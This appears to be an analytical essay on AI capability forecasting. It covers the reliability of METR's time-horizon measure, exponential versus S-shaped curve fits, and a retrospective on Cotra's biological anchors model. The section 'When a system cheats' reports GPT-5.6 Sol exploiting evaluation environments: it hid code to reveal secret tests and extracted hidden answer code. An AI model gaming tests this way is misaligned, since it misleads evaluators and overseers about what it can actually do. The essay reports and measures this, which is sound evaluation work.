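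Critics had noticed this weakness earlier. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics were public, so a company could improve its models' horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without intending to. In a reply under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors said the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars. That was reasonable for measuring growth across a range from seconds to hours, but it is much less adequate for comparing two companies' latest models.

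### How long does a task take a person?

The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR's values suggest, because the largest values in a noisy set tend to be overestimates. One of Barry's corrections would lower the 50% horizons of the strongest systems by about 30%, but he can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

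Failed attempts suggest a correction in the opposite direction. If someone works on a task for six hours and gives up, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, but METR's average leaves it out. Kwa says this is because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Accounting for failed attempts produced ErnestScribbler's increase of 28–47%. We can't assume that the two corrections cancel out, since they come from different analyses and Barry's is very uncertain.

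METR's choice of whom to time is another convention. The people it times have little background on the specific project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and METR thinks their times probably overstate how long the same work takes someone who knows the code. Top engineers at AI companies would be faster still. If METR timed them instead, every task would count as shorter and every horizon would be lower, even though the AI systems had done the same work.

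Errors of this kind affect the growth rate less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Such an error shifts the whole series up or down, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. He couldn't test one exception. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the error would grow with task length and could distort the growth rate too.

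### When a system cheats

The rule with the largest measured effect concerns cheating, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a run as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

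METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

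Each of the lower two figures can be defended. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who needs the work actually done. But a system that cheats may also have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Discarding those runs avoids that guess but leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. This is why the upper limit is an absurd 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, even though every task in the suite takes less than 30 hours. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of software ability, though the result would be useful to a security team.

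METR had fixed its standard rule in advance, which is what a forecaster would want from whoever resolves a question. Under that rule, a question about "METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol" would presumably have resolved at 11.3 hours, a figure METR doesn't trust. Applying the rule also takes judgement. Programs and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide which to rescore. How much a model cheats can also depend on how METR words the instructions.

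METR relied on other evidence to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is sensible in a safety assessment, but once an evaluator uses the trend to interpret a doubtful result, that result can no longer serve as an independent test of the trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

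### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

Even if the timings were perfect and the runs honest, construct validity would still be in question, because a task that takes a person longer isn't necessarily harder for an AI system. METR's equation relies on the stronger assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

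Nguyen and Fithian compared their new models with a version of METR's equation that uses the same slope β for every system. This was a stronger baseline than METR's standard, published version. Barry had found that it predicted results on unseen task families better, and it also did better on eleven of Nguyen and Fithian's twelve measures.

Nguyen and Fithian's simpler model replaces log₂(t) with a flexible curve:

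log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can be steep in some places and almost flat in others, but it can never decrease, so longer tasks can't become easier on average. All 26 systems share the same f, so it shows how human time converts into difficulty for AI systems in general. METR had tried splines before without success. The two statisticians think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each system.

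Their fuller model comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. It treats AI systems as pupils and METR's tasks as exam questions, and the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty determines the chance of success. A task's difficulty is hidden. It depends on the task's human time through f, but can be adjusted up or down for the task's family and for the task itself, so one 20-minute task can be much harder for a system than another.

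This model also accounts for the similarity between a system's repeated runs on the same task. METR's equation treats the runs as independent. If they were, all of a system's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but this actually happens 83% of the time. After a system has passed a task seven times, an eighth run adds very little information, so the model gives it less weight.

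Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation to test the models out of sample. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until they had left out each group once. Splitting a family across groups could have inflated the models' measured accuracy, because they could then have been tested on tasks nearly identical to ones they were fitted to.

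The comparison of the two new models with the baseline used four scores. Two were the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which works in the same way as a language model's loss. The other two test the horizons directly, one near 50% and one near 80%, and penalise a horizon when the system fails a shorter task or passes a longer one. With three ways of weighting the task families, this made twelve comparisons, and both new models had better average scores than the baseline in all of them.

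However, much of the improvement comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from around the time of GPT-4. For most individual systems, the margin of error is too wide to show a difference, and for the strongest systems the old and new curves are nearly the same. The paper therefore changes the time horizon estimates for past systems more than those for current ones.

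The reason is a flat stretch in f between about 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a typical 2-minute one. On either side of this stretch, difficulty rises roughly in line with METR's assumption. A system with a horizon of 3 minutes therefore needs only a modest improvement to reach 30 minutes, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart. Some of the new estimates for systems in this range fall outside METR's published 95% intervals.

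Nguyen and Fithian then compared METR's published horizons with the ability scores, α, from their fuller model. They stretched and shifted the scores, which have no natural unit, to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The ability scores matched METR's horizons more closely than the fuller model's horizons did.

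In METR's equation the logarithm of the horizon is α/β, so with a shared slope the horizon is the ability score in different units. The fuller model converts its ability score into a horizon by passing it back through the bent curve f, and the bend shifts horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. But the ability score itself stays close to METR's value, because it depends on a system's results on all the tasks, and most of them lie outside the bend.

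The match shouldn't count as independent confirmation, since both series come from the same runs and the rescaling was chosen to make them match. It does suggest that METR's chart measures general ability on this suite well, including the spacing between systems. It gives less support to the translation into human hours, which made the chart famous and which people extrapolate. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data don't show whether f stays straight beyond that point.

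### Outside METR's suite

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks represent real software work and that METR had timed them well. Across METR's task suite as a whole, the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether AI models succeed at it, but the relationship is sometimes weak on other tasks.

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to other subjects, adjusting for human failure rates and for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Kwa and Cheng found little correlation between how long questions about videos took people and how well AI did on them, and concluded that the metric was not sound for those questions. In 2026, Mertens and colleagues used thousands of evaluations by workers and found that the time tasks take people was also a poor predictor of AI success across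 a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

A low time horizon can still be a usable measurement of a weak ability. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times lower than for software, largely because AI systems are poor at interpreting images. But if a long video question is no harder than a short one, there is no meaningful length at which success falls to 50%. Kwa also mentions a set of paid freelance software jobs on which OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and the success rate. Price should track an engineer's hours fairly well, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

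*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) is more favourable to METR's method, finding that it gave clear rankings on a collection of mathematical programming problems. A differently shaped curve produced similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper still treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, affected by the choice of people and problems, rather than as a fixed property of the AI system.

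Software work inside an AI company is a closer comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for coding agents working without help on the company's own research tasks. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. A logistic curve drawn through the midpoints of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below even the lowest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also did much better on tasks that involved monitoring training runs (79%) than on those that involved writing code to run finished models (25%).

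In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about current abilities. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. He is right that real work is messier and that the gap is large. But a rough curve through two bands of estimated times is a weaker measurement than METR's. OpenAI's tasks and standards of success also differ from METR's, so the two numbers can both be correct for the tasks they cover.

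METR had made much the same point about its own tasks, warning on its website that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It also reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Kwa adds that the problem may well persist because companies can train their models on anything a program can mark, so automatically marked tests will tend to overstate what those models can do. He still defends the measure as a way to estimate the rate of improvement on software and research tasks over several orders of magnitude, but he cares much less about the exact horizon of any one system.

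The suite has also been running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in its February progress report. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

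*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. For example, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to a researcher's work than writing a function to pass a hidden test is, but somebody has to judge the answers, so the results depend more on the judges than they did when a program scored every run.

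## Exponential and S-shaped curves through the same data

METR's chart describes past systems, so a forecaster has to extend the series to predict what AI will do in 2027. The forecaster must choose how many past years to use and what shape of curve to fit, and the data don't determine either choice.

### Which years to count

METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope shows how long the horizon takes to double. In January 2026 METR published three doubling times, each fitted to data starting from a different date. The last column below projects Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon two years forward from November 2025 at each doubling time.

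| Systems released since | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.6 | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 8.2 | 1,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the slowest rate leads to tasks of less than two weeks and the fastest to tasks of about 40 weeks. All three forecasts assume exponential growth.

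A long window contains more systems, so one or two unusual releases matter less. But companies have changed how they build AI, so an old rate may no longer apply, which favors a short window. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older, smaller suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes. Extrapolating from those figures gives a horizon of about 500 hours in November 2027 instead of 1,600.

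Some of the faster growth since 2023 may come from the scale itself. On the new suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is six doublings, and about two and a half of them fall in the range up to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. They don't dispute the exponential pattern, and growth stayed fast above that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, nine months before Opus 4.5 reached 320, so the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

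Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when she forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She reached this sensible compromise by judgment rather than by a formula. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

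Later evidence favours the faster rates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. According to that report, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three rates in the table give horizons of 14, 24 and 49 hours for Astra's release in early September. If a working week means 40 hours, the rate since 2019 was much too slow. The report is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks again, so we can't use it to choose between the two faster rates.

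### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, kept METR's horizons but changed the shape of the curve. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, took 15 systems that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

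Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. The constant γ is the ceiling, while δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The horizon gains the most minutes per day at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and its growth slows after that. Ge and colleagues' best fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, using data that ended earlier, and found an inflection far in the future.

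The paper's second model separates a system's base ability from its reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. Companies began training models specifically for this with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The model multiplies the two:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Base ability (b) and reasoning ability (r) both follow sigmoids, and r counts only for systems trained to reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the horizon kept growing because reasoning improved quickly as base ability levelled off, and growth will stop without another breakthrough of similar size.

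Ge and colleagues support the idea with a proof about the product of several evenly spaced sigmoids. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, more and more slowly between inflections, and hardly at all after the last. This simplified version doesn't match METR's chart well, because its percentage growth rate only falls, while METR's doubling times have become shorter. Growth in the fitted model can speed up, because the model includes no contribution from reasoning before o1-preview.

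### Errors in minutes and in doublings

The paper compares its curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a curve and METR's horizons. The square root of this error gives the size of a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fit minimised or matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes | Errors in minutes |
| Two-part sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes | Passes and failures on tasks |
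| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Errors in log-minutes |
| Two-part flexible curve | 512 | 23 minutes | Passes and failures on tasks |
| Two-part exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Passes and failures on tasks |

The single sigmoid appears to fit far better than the other curves, but it is the only one fitted to the quantity in the second column. Suppose a curve gives 2 minutes for an early system whose horizon was 1 minute, and 150 minutes for a recent system whose horizon was 170 minutes. The recent system's squared error is 400 times the early one's when measured in minutes, but the early system's is about 30 times the recent one's when measured in doublings, as on a logarithmic scale. A fit in minutes therefore follows the newest systems closely and is barely affected by the old ones, while a fit in log-minutes gives equal percentage errors the same weight whatever the system's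 age.

Logarithms suit these data better, because longer horizons have larger uncertainties. Epoch AI also takes logarithms of METR's horizons in its study of whether progress has accelerated. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that passes within 5 minutes of the central estimates is far more precise than the measurements.

The bottom row of the table is another reason for caution. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential if reasoning contributes almost nothing, so it should be able to fit at least about as well as METR's curve. Its error is eight times larger, which must be largely because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that their models have more adjustable constants than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

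### The systems that came next

New systems allow a better test. The paper doesn't state the sigmoid's ceiling, but we can estimate it, because a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. On the old suite, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. A curve that passes between them is at about 100 minutes at the inflection in June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

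The ceiling can't be much higher than that. A mean squared error of 27 over 15 systems gives a total squared error of about 410, so the curve can't miss any one system by more than about 20 minutes. It must therefore be below 130 minutes at Grok 4's release, and lower still at the inflection a month earlier. The ceiling is twice the curve's height at the inflection, so it must be below 260 minutes.

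| System | Suite | 50% horizon | Compared with a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 289 minutes | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | New | 431 minutes | 2.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | 719 minutes | 3.6 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New | at least 960 minutes | at least 4.8 times |

Opus 4.5 provides the cleanest comparison, because METR measured it on the same task suite that produced the sigmoid's data. METR had published the result before the preprint appeared, but the fit didn't include it. This result alone can't refute the curve, because its 95% interval starts at 110 minutes. Opus 4.6, which METR added to the chart eleven days after the date on the preprint, is stronger evidence because its interval starts at 318 minutes.

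The single sigmoid has failed, even after allowing for the change of task suite. Of the systems METR retested, GPT-5 gained the most from the new tasks, with a 55% longer horizon. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion gives 310 minutes, or about 400 if it started from the upper limit of 260. Opus 4.6 exceeds both, even on private tasks alone. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it is unclear how far Mythos Preview is above the ceiling, but an error large enough to bring it down to three or four hours is very unlikely.

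The two-part model is harder to judge. It stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes at METR's long-run rate gives about 6.4 hours on that date. The reasoning term can at most double after its inflection, and base ability should be near its limit by then, so the model probably levels off at around 13 hours. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is about three times that. This counts against the model too, though the estimate of its ceiling is rough and the Astra figure is from a different set of tasks.

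Ge and colleagues had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the disclaimer despite its firmer title, which states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially". The new systems' results refute the sigmoid as a description of where the horizon was heading, but not the warning about fragility. METR's long-run exponential also turned out too low.

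### Why the early part of an S-curve can't fix its ceiling

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the equation for a logistic curve, the kind of sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted, as exponential growth minus a small term:

growth per unit of time = kA − kA²/K

A is the growing quantity, k is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the second term is 1% of the first, so it is almost impossible to notice. The equation implies the following gaps between an S-curve and the exponential it resembles at the start.

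| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | S-curve is lower by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

The last row is the inflection point, where the S-curve is only one doubling behind the exponential. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings. Comparing many systems reduces the uncertainty, but METR tests them on the same tasks, so the errors in their estimates are partly shared. Two S-curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 hours would differ by less than 2% at Opus 4.6's level. One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve is that small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Ge and colleagues had data on only three systems from after their estimated inflection point.

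Testing on results left out of the fit doesn't solve the problem if those results come from the same period. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis posted online, fitted four curves to METR's newer data: an exponential, two that grow faster and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, including on a score based on predicting left-out results. The average date for a one-month horizon was September 2028 with the exponential, and November 2027 and January 2028 with the two faster curves. The curve that levels off almost never reached one month. A commenter from METR objected that data going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or something slightly faster, but adding the older systems barely changed the comparison.

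The sigmoid's failure therefore rules out one low ceiling but provides very little evidence about higher ones. An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have passed every test so far. Growth could also slow first on work that METR's suite doesn't cover. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to extend METR's curve to all research work.

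*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but mocks the use of this truism as a reply to a forecast. Its example is an epidemic, which slows because the virus runs out of people to infect. A forecaster can estimate an epidemic's upper limit from the size of the population before growth slows, but nobody has a comparable figure for time horizons. Ge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own model. They say that fitting curves can't show whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and that this is a question for people who know the technology.

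## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

A forecaster who extends METR's curve still has to decide how long a horizon would be enough to transform society. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to set a threshold instead. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, so she used the computation behind it as a guide to how much training compute a transformative AI model would need. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

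Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) introduced the model and warned that its estimates were "very much in flux". Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, nonetheless calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s.

Cotra forecast the year in which one project could afford to train a single model that would be transformative when running in many copies, which is narrower than forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she describes affordability as a proxy for arrival, which could come earlier or later.

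### From the brain to training compute

The model starts with how much computing a brain does. Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, had put this at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The middle value, 10¹⁵, comes from about 10¹⁵ synapses that each pass on about one signal a second, at roughly one operation per signal. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explanation of the model on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra then multiplied this by ten because AI seemed somewhat less efficient than nature. A brain-like AI model would therefore need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run.

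Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and nobody knows how much more for a model of this size. Cotra used six different estimates, called "anchors".

The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, hardly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Cotra raised the estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because the lower figure implied that AI systems of the time had a good chance of already being transformative. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ FLOP per second per animal, about as much as a nematode worm needs, gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

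Three neural network anchors assume an AI model with the brain's processing power and about 10¹⁵ parameters, and use a scaling law to estimate how much data it needs. They differ in the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine, but may be ten years for founding a company. The genome anchor also assumes the brain's processing power, but gives the model only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome.

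The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, and the weights from Astral Codex Ten.

| Anchor | Horizon, where it applies | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Several years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
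| Neural network, long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, or seventeen with the unadjusted lifetime figure.

### From compute to a year

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, so it makes a good example. A typical horizon within its range is 3 × 10⁴ seconds, about one working day. The scaling law implies roughly 10¹⁴ pieces of training data, each of them one horizon long:

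10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 3 × 10⁴ seconds × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

This requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve it every two to three years. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected this amount to double every 2.5 years. She assumed that the largest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and would then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The table uses a halving time of 2.5 years for the requirement and a budget ceiling that starts at $200 billion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

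| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 10²⁰ | $420 billion | 4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the requirement is about 20 million times what anyone can afford. That ratio falls to a little over 2,000 by 2035 and reaches 1 in 2044.

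Cotra's full model uses a wide range of values for each anchor and combines the ranges by weight. It gives an 8% chance that training is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year is 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The median is later than in the example partly because the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the reserve together have 35% of the weight.

### What Cotra could measure and what she had to judge

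Researchers can measure past trends in hardware prices, training budgets and algorithmic efficiency, and can compare forecasts of them with the outcomes a few years later. But no experiment in 2020 could show whether training a transformative model is more like a human childhood or more like evolution, or whether the long-horizon anchor should get a weight of 15% or 50%. Cotra named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty.

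Cotra's forecast varies widely with the settings she chooses. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her conservative settings give a median date of 2090 for transformative AI and a 2% chance that it arrives by 2036, while her aggressive settings give a median of 2040 and a 45% chance.

How to combine the anchors is also a judgement. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* presents a review by the economist David Roodman, who mainly criticised the report's "ecumenical" approach. Averaging the distributions treats the anchors as rival hypotheses and gives a result almost as wide as the disagreement between them. If the anchors were independent measurements of one quantity, the standard method would be to multiply the distributions, which would give a narrower result. The anchors seem more like rival hypotheses, but in that case the weights are just Cotra's degrees of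 belief.

### How the inputs turned out

Cotra was the first to revise the forecast. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The first reason she listed, in rough order of importance, was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had been imagining a model that could do almost anything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, since the rest would soon follow. She had also decided that the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible.

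The two largest revisions changed an interpretive rule and a judgement about the anchors. The last was the plainest factual correction, that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computing as she had assumed.

Cotra assumed that the data a model needs grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. In Hoffmann's Chinchilla result, a better scaling law, the data grows faster. Because Cotra held the model's size fixed at roughly that of a brain, the new law implied more training data and a later date for transformative AI, even though it let developers train better models for the same money. One reader asked under the post why anyone would fix the size. Doing so only makes sense if a machine needs about as many parameters as the analogy with the brain suggests.

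The retrospective of 2026 compares the forecast's measurable inputs with what happened. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data to assess Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, even though she was predicting billion-dollar training runs when the largest had cost a few million. But she forecast that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the observed figure was 200%. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that difference, and longer training runs, which the model left out, account for part of the rest.

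Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a gain of nearly 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative model than on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. She acknowledged that her estimate had little support, writing, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

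Her adjustment explains only about a third of the error in the yearly rate. The rest was already in the measurement, which was accurate for image classifiers but had poor construct validity as a proxy for frontier AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in later research, the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

How much did each error matter to the date? The next table changes one thing at a time in the medium-horizon example.

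| Change | Year training becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Ten times as much compute per dollar throughout | 2041 |
| Short-horizon anchor | 2037 |
| Long-horizon anchor | 2054 |
| Algorithms improve at the AlexNet rate | 2038 |
| Algorithmic efficiency triples every year | 2032 |
| The same, until the total gain reaches 1,000-fold | 2043 |

The tenfold error in the starting price moves the date by three years, and the error in the growth rate moves it by twelve, because a wrong rate compounds. Cotra also set a limit, purely by judgement, on how far algorithms could ever improve, which for this anchor was about a thousandfold. The last row shows that with this limit in place, correcting the growth rate hardly changes the date, which the retrospective doesn't discuss. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, it reached the limit in 2026. This comparison is loose, because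 the limit applied to training a transformative model, which nobody has done. The forecast date was too late because both the rate and the limit were too low.

Astral Codex Ten plays down the choice of anchor because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. With Cotra's original rates, this understates how much the choice matters, since the short and long horizons give dates 17 years apart. If efficiency triples every year, the gap shrinks to six years, with dates of 2029 and 2035.

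The retrospective also argues that METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can already do tasks of that length. This confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's, which is the wait for useful feedback during training. She put the horizon for predicting text at about one second, and models trained largely on text prediction now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, their success is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, although companies have since added training on longer tasks.

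With Epoch AI's figures as inputs, Davidson's version gives a median of 2030 for AGI. The retrospective cites the match with what many forecasters now expect as a point in the method's favour. But those forecasters have seen the same recent data, so the agreement doesn't test the method. The 2030 median is a new forecast that hasn't resolved yet.

Some critics noticed the weak point early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two parameters, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. His main concern was Moore's law, and he mentioned algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation company Apollo Research, later argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. This helps explain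 why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

### Does the brain carry any information about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain's computation can't be used to predict when engineers will build an intelligent machine, because their method may use computation quite differently. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the debate, paraphrases Yudkowsky as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

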